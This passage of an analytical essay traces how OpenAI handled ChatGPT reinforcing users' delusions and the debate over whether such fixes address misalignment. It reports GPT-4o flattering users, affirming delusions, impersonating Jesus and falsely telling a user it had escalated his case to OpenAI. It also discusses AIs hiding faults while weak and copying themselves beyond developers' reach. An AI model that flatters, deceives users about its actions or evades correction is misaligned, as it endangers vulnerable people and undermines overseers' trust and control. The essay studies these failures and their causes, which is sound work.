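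OpenAI kept the safer default for everyone else. It did not restore GPT-4o to free users, even after it became clear that GPT-5 was less popular, and its October update went further in the same direction. If engagement had overridden everything else, OpenAI would likely have gone back to the old default during the August protests.

### Adler and the race with rivals

In mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. Customers could now choose a personality for it, such as candid, quirky or friendly, and verified adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that after the erotica plan caused an outcry, Altman told critics that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and insisted that it was keeping its guardrails around mental health. Later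 that month he took questions on a livestream, most of them about GPT-4o. He said the model was harming some users in ways they didn't want, but that paying adults would keep it for now.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had studied Brooks's conversation, replied in a New York Times opinion essay, which DT Next ran in shortened form as *Moral hazard*. Adler led product safety in 2021, when OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models because it had no safe way to manage them and some users were forming intense attachments. He wanted proof that the risks had gone. OpenAI had just published its first estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, but without earlier figures nobody could tell whether things had improved. He proposed regular public reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other harms.

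Adler thinks OpenAI wants its products to be safe and blames the race with its rivals. When he interviewed there in 2020, the company's charter warned against a competitive race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. Early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention, Altman welcomed the new competitor and promised to move up some releases. Adler found the same pressure elsewhere. Elon Musk's xAI published its safety framework late, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both seemed to break promises to release safety-test results before major launches, and Anthropic relaxed some of its commitments. The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* draws on Adler's essay to argue that the problem is structural and that laws must make safety compulsory.

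Adler left OpenAI before the April update, so he did not witness the decisions of 2025. His explanation also fits awkwardly with his own calculation that OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy with less than ten dollars' worth of computing. A company in a hurry skips tests that are slow or expensive, but this test was quick and inexpensive. Competition may still have mattered by drawing staff's attention to features and rankings, so that nobody made sure the test was in place. Adler doesn't document this, though it would be harder to document than a cancelled test.

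### Code Orange

Hill and Valentino-DeVries published stronger evidence of competitive pressure a few weeks after Adler's essay. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack said that Turley sent all staff an urgent message in October declaring a "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

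According to Quartz, OpenAI labels urgent work yellow, orange or red, and it issued a red alert on 1 December. Google's rival chatbot, Gemini, was catching up. Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT at the expense of other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI was also to pause work on its video generator, Sora, for eight weeks, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*.

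One of Altman's instructions was to make "better use of user signals". He also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same question and choose the better one. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, warned that this could bring back sycophancy and send more users into delusions. His worry is reasonable after what happened in April, though other signals and tests can keep user feedback from producing flattery.

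Code Orange shows that OpenAI had an engagement target and that the head of ChatGPT thought the safer model was making it harder to reach. Code Orange came two months after GPT-5's release, so it cannot have delayed that model, but it may have weakened a correction already in place. OpenAI has acknowledged that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A warmer tone need not mean agreement with false beliefs, and the reporting on Code Orange contains no example of OpenAI relaxing a safeguard to reach the 5 per cent target. In February 2026, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 per cent a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. That figure doesn't show whether a friendlier manner contributed to the growth.

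### GPT-4o's final withdrawal

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now had the qualities GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention delusions. According to the Journal, officials also said internally that they had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

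The Journal pointed out that even 0.1 per cent could have meant hundreds of thousands of people. The figure was low partly because OpenAI required users to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for every new chat. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the model's withdrawal. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, thought the withdrawal was overdue and said that many people were "still in their delusion".

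OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o about six months after it first tried to retire the model and more than three months after Altman said that it was harming some users. By then few people still used GPT-4o and its replacements had become warmer, so critics can fairly say that the company acted on a known danger only once it had little to lose commercially. OpenAI could answer that the August removal had failed because it was too sudden, and that a gradual one gave attached users time to adjust and better models to move to. Either reason would have led to a delay, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that by February some users were still attached enough to build their own versions of the model. OpenAI also continued to offer the original to software developers.

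## The case that such fixes do not reach the cause

A faster correction would have done little to reassure Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. They discuss delusional users in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 page in the book's online supplement.

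They are not arguing that small harms now foreshadow larger ones later. They grant that chatbots also do a lot of good, and mention medical diagnoses that had stumped doctors. What worries them is how little control developers have over what training produces. Their case has four steps:

1. Chatbots can explain why feeding a delusion is wrong.
2. They feed delusions anyway.
3. Developers tried for months to stop this and failed.
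4. Training therefore produces behaviour that nobody intended, and further training hides the behaviour without removing its source.

If the last step is right, OpenAI could make every repair described so far and still not know what a more powerful successor would do.

### What a chatbot knows

When asked in the abstract, ChatGPT will explain why nobody should tell a person on the edge of psychosis that he is a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe. But in long conversations, it repeatedly told such people that. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a man called John, who agrees that flattery inflames psychosis but keeps flattering his pre-psychotic friends. They argue that nobody should give John great power, even if he helps many other people and even if his friends were already vulnerable.

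John's conduct is bad whether or not it caused a breakdown, and the same is true of ChatGPT's. This answers the common objection that, among hundreds of millions of users, some would have become psychotic anyway, so one can doubt that ChatGPT caused any particular breakdown.

ChatGPT may not know better in the way John does. John presumably remembers his principles while talking to his friends. A chatbot's reply depends heavily on the preceding text, and a good answer to a textbook question doesn't show that the same knowledge shapes its replies deep into a shared fantasy. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this on another page of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They write that six hours into such a conversation, ChatGPT may in some sense have forgotten what it knows, or it may be pursuing something other than the user's good, perhaps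 a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat tone in the user's messages. "Ultimately, we can only speculate," they write.

Allan Brooks's experience fits both explanations, that the chatbot forgets and that it has other aims. He escaped his delusion partly by describing ChatGPT's claims to a different chatbot, which quickly identified them as baseless. New York Times reporters then found that the second chatbot could slip into the same behaviour. Modest remedies, such as having a separate model with a fresh view check long conversations, might work if the trouble is forgetting, but a reminder will not help much if the chatbot has other aims.

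### How hard developers had tried

OpenAI tried to stop ChatGPT from flattering users in April 2025, but the problem persisted into August. Before the complaints about flattery, ChatGPT's system prompt told it to "match the user's vibe". By 28 April OpenAI had replaced that passage with an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The company also promised better training and more guardrails. Most of the press reports that Yudkowsky and Soares cite came out well after these changes. In July the writer Kaj Sotala showed that it was still easy to get chatbots to feed delusions, and on 19 August ChatGPT was still flattering people, even though GPT-5 had become the default.

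This record shows that the behaviour persisted, but the effort to stop it was smaller than the record suggests. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was too flattering, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that developers had announced little about delusions specifically, and they rely on the efforts against flattery in general. But the persistence of a harm that a company largely left alone for three months is weak evidence about whether its methods work. GPT-5, released in August, is a fairer test because OpenAI had deliberately trained it against flattery. Yudkowsky and Soares quote in a note OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 more than halved sycophantic replies in the company's own tests.

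### A bad target or an unintended drive

OpenAI's diagnosis of the April update suggests that the model flattered users because the thumbs-up signal rewarded flattery, rather than because of a drive nobody intended. On this view, training worked, and the fault lay with the people who chose what to reward, who could choose better next time.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend a general version of this view. They run the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes and ended up with a species that invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains very little of what a brain learns, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains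 AI models, adjusts every connection in the network. They think "you do get what you train for" because training works more like a person's upbringing, and someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Training can go wrong in two ways, and the dispute is partly about which one led chatbots to reinforce delusions. Developers may reward the wrong thing, such as approval when they want honest help. Or a model may learn to pursue something other than what they reward, because several aims can earn the same score in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Better rewards fix the first problem but may not fix the second.

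Yudkowsky and Soares's theory includes both badly chosen training targets and motives that differ from what the training aimed at. In a passage from their book that Barnett and colleagues quote, they deny any simple relationship between what programmers think they are asking for and "what an AI actually gets trained to do", or between that training and the motives that develop. S.K., a commenter on LessWrong, also defends the theory by pointing to badly chosen targets in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply to Mechanize. According to S.K., GPT-4o's training favoured flattery even though OpenAI's Model Spec forbids it, and AIs generally learn whatever simple stand-in for the real goal earns the reward.

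Yudkowsky seems to blame the rewards used in training. Commenting on *AI Induced Psychosis*, Tim Hua's 2025 test of how chatbots respond to simulated users who are losing touch with reality, he predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and similar companies would "implicitly train their AIs to sycophancy". A later comment, apparently also his, suggests that sycophancy and AI-induced insanity come directly from any reinforcement learning on human responses. If that is his view, he and his opponents largely agree on the immediate cause but disagree about how easily a company can find a better training target. Yudkowsky has some reasons for pessimism. He would train a model to tell users bluntly when it thinks they are wrong, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Craziness Notes* that the average user would not like that best.

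OpenAI had trained its models on human feedback before the April update, so removing the thumbs-up signal could not have ended the delusions. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's explanation, notes that the update made them much worse but did not start them. Mowshowitz also recalls that, about ten years earlier, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy had warned that an AI built to win human approval might produce a "hyper-efficient memetic virus", an idea that spreads from person to person like an infection.

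It is much harder to show that GPT-4o acquired aims that its training did not reward. The best candidate is its fondness for spirals and recursion, which nobody seems to have rewarded on purpose. Adele Lopez, whose account Mowshowitz summarises, collected cases of chatbots adopting mystical characters, or "spiral personas". These characters persuaded users to set up online communities and argue for AI rights, which led to more spiral personas. Most cases did not involve psychosis. S.K. says Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 share the obsession, and calls it an alien drive that people struggle to explain.

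But a habit can be unexplained without being a drive. Lopez found far fewer of these characters before OpenAI's update of 27 March 2025, which suggests that a particular change in training encouraged them. Mowshowitz thinks that little or no intention lay behind them, and that some chatbot replies spread because they are better at getting people to repost them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that chatbots have a strategy either. They observe that after ChatGPT convinced a hedge fund manager of its fantasies, it did not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to talk to it.

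Barnett and colleagues also reject the word "alien", because antisemitism, cheating and the other faults on Yudkowsky and Soares's list are all familiar in people. Flattery is familiar too, and Mowshowitz relays John Wentworth's comparison with rulers whose subordinates tell them only what they want to hear, as happened before the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward. But behaviour need not be alien to be dangerous. S.K. replies that if AIs had human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from endorsing Nazism. Yudkowsky and Soares need the behaviour to be alien only to refute the hope that an AI trained on human writing will naturally acquire human kindness. Flattery is poor evidence against that hope, since many kind people flatter their friends.

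### A forecast that both sides could make

In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that companies would find ways to make chatbot-induced psychosis rarer, because it was visible and damaged the companies' reputations, and because current techniques are good at suppressing visible symptoms. They wrote that they would not be surprised to see the problem "mostly solved eventually". But they expected new failures to keep appearing as developers dealt with old ones, because training would not fix the underlying cause, which they identify as the fragile connection between what developers want and what an AI pursues.

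Yudkowsky and Soares's theory therefore fits both persistent and declining delusions. On their account, continuing delusions showed that developers could not control their models, and a decline would show only that developers had hidden the problem. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's work in general explains data after the fact and never makes clear predictions in advance.

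That is unfair to this forecast, which Yudkowsky and Soares published before anyone knew the outcome. Their claim about persistence also carried some risk, because they would have had no example if OpenAI had ended the delusions with one new system prompt in April. But a decline cannot favour them over the optimists, who also expect one. Suppose a reader thinks the two views equally likely, and gives a decline a 95 per cent chance if the optimists are right and an 80 per cent chance if Yudkowsky and Soares are. Seeing a decline should then raise the reader's confidence in the optimists only from 50 to 54 per cent.

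The whack-a-mole part of the forecast is more useful because it can be tested. If a fix reaches the cause, a model trained to resist some delusions should also resist kinds its trainers never considered. If the fix only covers a symptom, the model should keep failing on those other kinds. Claude Sonnet 4 responded well to Hua's simulated users, most of whom had recently suffered something like a divorce or the loss of a job, but it encouraged grandiose ideas on Spiral-Bench, a test whose simulated users are more like internet cranks. Mowshowitz reports Hua's guess that the visible stress of his characters made the difference. A model that had learned to be careful with people who seem unwell would behave this way, and a developer who tested it only on such people could believe it had learned not to encourage delusions.

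This test has a limit, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect new failures to keep appearing only until AIs are clever enough to fake the behaviour that engineers are looking for. After that, a lack of new failures would fit their view too. Barnett and colleagues compare such suspicions to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is implausible without specific evidence. The comparison is less apt for chatbots that have reinforced delusions, because they have already harmed some people, though nothing suggests a plot.

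Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that today's models are "noisy sources of evidence" and that lessons from them may not carry over to a superintelligence. They should therefore be cautious about drawing conclusions from bad behaviour as well as good. Their best reply is that companies train chatbots so hard to seem friendly that friendliness is weak evidence, while misbehaviour that survives the training is stronger evidence. This reply works for some of their examples but is weak for flattery, which OpenAI's training had encouraged.

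### Only one attempt

The single-shot premise would hold even if OpenAI had prevented every delusion. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the period before any AI can kill everyone or prevent people from changing it, and the period after. Developers can safely test their methods only in the earlier period, but the methods must work on the first attempt in the later one, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

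They imagine testing whether a co-worker would make a good national dictator by letting him rule a town. The trial would show little, because the townspeople could still overpower him and he would know it. Developers might trick a weak AI into believing that it could seize power, but the test would then cover only an AI gullible enough to be tricked. A long record of success doesn't guarantee success in new conditions either. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in a huge range of cases, with only small anomalies such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but it would give wrong answers for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light.

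OpenAI corrected ChatGPT entirely within the earlier period. Eugene Torres survived to tell reporters his story, and GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from replacing it. An AI that killed the people who might complain, or copied itself somewhere its developer could not reach, would end this process of correction before anyone could repair anything. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept that OpenAI fixed a chatbot and take almost no comfort from it.

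Barnett and colleagues dispute the sharp division between the two periods. Most technologies develop gradually, and they expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They suggest Microsoft is in that position, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. Likewise, a society that used genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent would have many chances to correct its mistakes before any generation could overpower everyone else.

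Gradual progress would give developers more practice, and on systems closer to the dangerous ones, but there would still be a first time that an AI could win against humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to dragons, which will roast their keepers once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues fairly object that nobody has any evidence about dragons. Much depends on whether an AI in the middle stage would reveal its faults. Developers would learn a lot from one that grabbed at every small chance of winning, but very little from one that waited for a good chance. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that AIs may show no unmistakably alarming behaviour while still too weak to be dangerous. GPT-4o's failures were visible in its transcripts, but nobody claims that it had any reason to hide them.

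### What repairs can teach

Repairing visible failures might still teach developers methods that work on stronger systems. Barnett and colleagues credit such repairs with the whole improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which models became far better at following instructions. They argue that OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them, without finding a single solution to alignment. They also think the most plausible future risks already have precedents, such as sycophancy. If they are right, fixing sycophancy in today's chatbots is good practice for handling those risks.

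Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to answering this in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, with the story of OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to see the wreck of the Titanic. It fitted its submersible with sensors to warn of a failing hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency. The submersible made several more dives and imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warnings are useful only to people who understand them, and that AI researchers have no theory good enough to say which signs matter or what to do about them. Engineers could work out from the wreckage why the hull had failed, but they think that after a disaster with a superintelligence, experts would still not know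 what the AI had been thinking.

The story resembles OpenAI's decision to release the April update despite its testers' doubts, but not what followed, since OpenAI diagnosed the problem and withdrew the update within days without a theory of what was happening inside the model. Engineers have often made machines safer before fully understanding them, so there is good reason to expect some benefit from practice.

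Some of these methods would carry over better than others. Letting testers' doubts block a launch makes sense for any model, and so does distrusting users' approval when the model was trained to win it. Clinicians' advice on how to answer a man who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts is useful mainly for chatbots. OpenAI learned all of this from a model that flattered users openly, so the episode gave its staff no practice with a model that behaves well only while they are watching.

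## How long the correction took

OpenAI began withdrawing the April update three days after finishing its release. Almost seventeen months passed between GPT-4o's release and the first update that OpenAI trained with clinicians' help to handle delusions. Neither figure measures how quickly OpenAI responded to reports that ChatGPT was feeding delusions, which depends on when the company first received one.

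The record supports a delay of months between reports of chatbot-reinforced delusions and OpenAI's response. The earliest known reports date from early 2025. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and the update aimed at delusions followed on 3 October. The most damaging finding would be that OpenAI held such reports for a year or more and did nothing. That would require a report from before August 2024 for GPT-5, or before October 2024 for the update, and none that old seems to have come to light.

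### The earliest reports

Some of the oldest dated complaints went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. It received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly the year to August 2025, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, some of them about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. Gizmodo obtained the complaints through a freedom-of-information request and printed eight, most of which concerned mental distress. The oldest of the eight, from February 2025, came from a self-described independent researcher who said ChatGPT had admitted to being dangerous and programmed to deceive. The researcher may have mistaken role-play for a confession, but nothing in the complaint suggests a crisis.

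The first clear report came in March 2025 from a mother in Utah, who said ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not complained to OpenAI because she could not find a contact number. Three more complaints followed in April. A user in Washington state described a 57-minute conversation on 11 April, two weeks before the April update, in which ChatGPT repeatedly assured the user that they were not hallucinating, then said those assurances might themselves have been hallucinations. A user in Virginia had believed for several weeks in assassination threats that ChatGPT presented as real, and had gone more than a day without sleep.

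These complaints are weak evidence about what OpenAI knew. The FTC had removed the names, so Gizmodo could not check the stories, and the 85 complaints it did not print may include older ones about delusions. People sent these complaints to the FTC, and nobody has shown that it passed any of them on to OpenAI.

In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received emails from users who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that Altman forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this "got it on our radar" as a new kind of behaviour. March is the earliest month in which the company is known to have had reports of this harm. The emails were easy to underrate because the users were delighted with ChatGPT and were not asking anyone to fix it.

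The delay could be counted from an earlier date, autumn 2024, when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others recruited to use it daily for a month. That would put the October 2025 update about a year late. The heaviest users fared worst, and their conversations sometimes included pet names and talk of AI consciousness. But the team was studying emotional attachment and had no measure of false beliefs. The study should have prompted someone to read heavy users' conversations more closely, but failing to do that is less serious than ignoring a report of delusion.

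The problem was public by the end of April. A Reddit user started a thread on the ChatGPT forum about a partner who claimed to have the answers to the universe, and it drew more than 1,500 replies, many from people with similar stories about friends and relatives. Rolling Stone published an article in May, and several outlets followed in June, according to the chronology in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

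The harm predates the thread. On 25 April, the day OpenAI finished releasing its flattering update, police shot dead Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder who charged at them with a knife. Nolan (2025) recounts in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Taylor had come to believe OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. His delusion must have formed while the late-March version was the default, so the April update is a poor starting point for measuring this harm.

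### Conversations that came to light later

Lawsuits can make the delay look longer than it was, because plaintiffs describe their whole history with ChatGPT and file long after the events. The case of Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, shows how the dates get confused. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) gives his account, which no court has yet tested.

Lines first used ChatGPT in August 2023, to write a poem for a pizzeria, and for months he asked it about meals, powerlifting and the stock market once or twice a month. GPT-4o became his default model in May 2024. That year doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder, and by the autumn he was using ChatGPT several times a week and had told it about his diagnosis and medication. None of these conversations was delusional. On 10 February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight to Chicago, and the crew diverted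 the plane to Denver to remove him.

On 1 March Lines told ChatGPT he believed he was the "son of man", a biblical title for Jesus. When he said he worried this might be a delusion, it described a possible "divine calling" and treated his doubt as part of the journey. Three weeks later it was answering him as Jesus and promising to appear in person. Lines took an overdose on 28 March. An emergency team found him unconscious after somebody requested a wellness check, and he spent almost two weeks in hospital.

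His delusional exchanges therefore began about seven months before the October update, although he had been using GPT-4o since 2024. His lawyers filed the lawsuit on 1 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms involving AI. IBTimes Australia's *Man Sues OpenAI After Claiming ChatGPT Fueled Belief He Was Jesus* reports that Lines needed six months to bring himself to read his own chat logs. His story became public with the filing, fifteen months after his overdose. That delay can't be counted as time OpenAI spent ignoring his case, because his lawyers' statement of the facts mentions no message to the company from him or his family.

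On 22 March, Lines told ChatGPT that what it was saying was false and that it was manipulating him. He was right, but he had complained to the chatbot, and nobody at OpenAI was searching conversations for users in his condition.

Lines's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew enough anyway. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored personal details, including his diagnosis, and they say the company's moderation software scores every message for risk in real time. But OpenAI could have stored those details without anyone there knowing about them. If the lawyers are right about the software, OpenAI could have detected Lines's crisis but failed to look for it. That would be a serious fault at the signal stage of the correction loop, but a different one from ignoring a complaint.

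Other plaintiffs' histories show the same pattern. Jacob Irwin had paid for ChatGPT since March 2024. He was sending it 10 to 20 messages a day, and they stayed focused on work through March 2025, even after a difficult break-up, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *J. Irwin AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025). Allan Brooks alleges in his lawsuit that he used ChatGPT normally for more than two years before it changed without warning, Fortune (2025) reported. His spiral began in May 2025 with a question about pi, he told a journalist in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026). Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose case did not involve delusion, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun the long exchange at issue in his family's lawsuit in September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). He first discussed suicide with ChatGPT in March, and the public learned of his case only when his parents sued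 in August.

In all these cases, the conversations turned dangerous in the spring of 2025. This suggests the worst of the harm began well after GPT-4o's release, but four people who went to court are a small and unrepresentative sample. Someone who had a quieter crisis in 2024 may never have connected it with ChatGPT.

Lines was already receiving replies that affirmed his delusion on 1 March, before OpenAI released the late-March version that it restored in April. So restoring the version before that might not have protected people like him. His mania began before those exchanges, so his case is better evidence that ChatGPT reinforced a delusion than that it started one.

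### What became of complaints to OpenAI

Brooks is the best-documented example of someone who reported the harm to OpenAI. He had spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days, according to Tech Justice Law. Once he saw through the delusion, he wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. Nolan, citing Steven Adler's study of the case, reports that the replies were mostly generic or beside the point. Staff advised Brooks on his personalisation settings and did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team, which deals with serious misuse and harm.

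Neither Adler's account nor Nolan's gives the dates of these messages. The spiral began in May 2025, so Brooks complained to OpenAI at most about three months before GPT-5 and five months before the October update. OpenAI handled his complaint badly, and nothing published links it to either change.

Adler also found that OpenAI already had classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks. Their results did not reach the rest of the company's safety process. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to distress.

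ChatGPT got in the way of reporting. It falsely told Brooks that it had passed their conversation to OpenAI, and the claim was so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether the chatbot could now do this and learned that it could not. An FTC complainant from Pennsylvania describes something similar in early April 2025, when ChatGPT claimed to be contacting human support every hour about lost files. A user who believes that a report has gone in has less reason to send a real one, and complaint counts miss anyone who does not send one.

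Two later lawsuits contain more serious allegations. In one, filed in April 2026, a woman says OpenAI knew that the man stalking her was dangerous. She says the company took her abuse notice seriously in its reply but did not follow up, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In the other, a plaintiff named Hebert, who filed without a lawyer, says OpenAI ignored four notifications about suicide between June and August 2025, Tech Observer reports. Neither allegation is proven.

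Whether OpenAI left reports unaddressed depends partly on what counts as addressing them. Brooks got no useful answer, and some people may still be waiting for one. But if changing the model that caused the harm counts, OpenAI took about five months from the first known reports to release GPT-5 and about seven to release the October update.

### The chronology

The table below lists the main events. Where a source gives only the month, so does the table.

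| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | Tech Justice Law |
| Autumn 2024 | OpenAI and MIT study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| 1 March 2025 | Lines tells ChatGPT that he believes he is the "son of man"; his lawyers mention no report to OpenAI | Tech Justice Law |
| March 2025 | A mother in Utah tells the FTC that ChatGPT is worsening her son's delusions | Gizmodo |
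| March 2025 | Altman and other leaders receive emails from users with extraordinary beliefs about ChatGPT | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases the flattering update | OpenAI's post-mortem |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins restoring the late-March version | OpenAI's post-mortem |
| Late April 2025 | A Reddit thread on "Chatgpt induced psychosis" draws more than 1,500 replies | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
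| May–June 2025 | Rolling Stone, then Futurism and others, publish the first press reports | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| May 2025 or later | Brooks writes to OpenAI's support staff | Nolan |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI admits that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion | OpenAI's August post |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
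| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates the default model to respond better to delusions and distress | OpenAI |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its own measurements of the update | OpenAI |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI's retirement notice |
| 1 July 2026 | Lines's lawyers file his complaint | AI Incident Database |

### Where the time went

The quickest correction took three days, from 25 April, when all users had the update, to 28 April, when the rollback began. It took about five days from when the first users received the update to when the rollback finished. OpenAI moved quickly at every stage because the signal was strong, the fault was obvious and an older model was ready to restore, but the delusions continued after the rollback.

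The emails to Altman are a better starting point for timing the correction of the delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not give the day in March when the first email arrived. If it came on 1 March, GPT-5 followed a little over five months later and the October update just over seven months later. If it came on 31 March, the intervals were about four and six months.

OpenAI probably spent much of that time recognizing the problem. It understood within a weekend that the April update was too flattering, but it took longer to see that users were losing touch with reality, even though Altman had asked colleagues to look into the emails in March. Johannes Heidecke's safety team had work to present by June, so the company recognized the problem at most about four months after the emails, and possibly much sooner. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the company working out what was happening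 from several sources, including the emails, the MIT study and the reaction to the April update.

Making the change took a few more months. After the rollback, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to avoid flattery and released it 101 days later. That interval is an imperfect measure of how long a repair takes, because GPT-5 was also a general upgrade that OpenAI would presumably have released anyway. The October update, which came eight weeks after GPT-5, is a better measure because OpenAI built it around clinicians' definitions of a bad reply.

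The change did not reach everyone at once. Paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o until February 2026, although from late September the router could override that choice in worrying conversations. Lines saw a difference by 30 October 2025, when he asked ChatGPT to speak as God and it replied that it could not impersonate a divine being. His lawyers cite the reply as proof that OpenAI could have prevented his delusions all along. It shows that OpenAI could do so by October, after months of work, but not that it had a remedy ready in March. His lawyers attribute the reply to GPT-4o, but the router may have sent his request to another model.

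The longest interval runs from GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024 to the October update, which is 508 days, or nearly seventeen months. About ten of those months passed before the emails arrived. If ChatGPT reinforced few delusions until early 2025, as the plaintiffs' histories suggest, most of the seventeen months was not delay. If the harm was already common, OpenAI lost those ten months because nobody told the company and it had no means of detecting the problem itself. Critics who use the seventeen-month figure have to assume, with little evidence, that the harm began with the model's release.

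However one counts the months after March, people were harmed during them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters do not date each case, so it is unclear how many of these crises a faster correction might have prevented.

### Set against the growth of AI

Optimists expect developers to fix each harm before AI becomes much more dangerous. Whether seven months is quick enough depends on how much AI improves in that time. One common measure is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines as the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses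 an 80 per cent success rate instead and estimates that the time horizon doubles every 4.2 months.

If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 3.4 in the seven months from the emails to the October update. Models that could do an hour's work when the emails arrived would be followed by models that could do nearly three and a half hours' work. The growth factor is about 2.4 for the five months from the emails to GPT-5, and about 19 for the seventeen months from GPT-4o's release to the October update. In the three days between the April update and the start of its rollback, task length would have grown by less than 2 per cent.

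These factors depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, task length would grow about fivefold in seven months and more than fiftyfold in seventeen, so a small disagreement about the trend matters far more over the longer interval.

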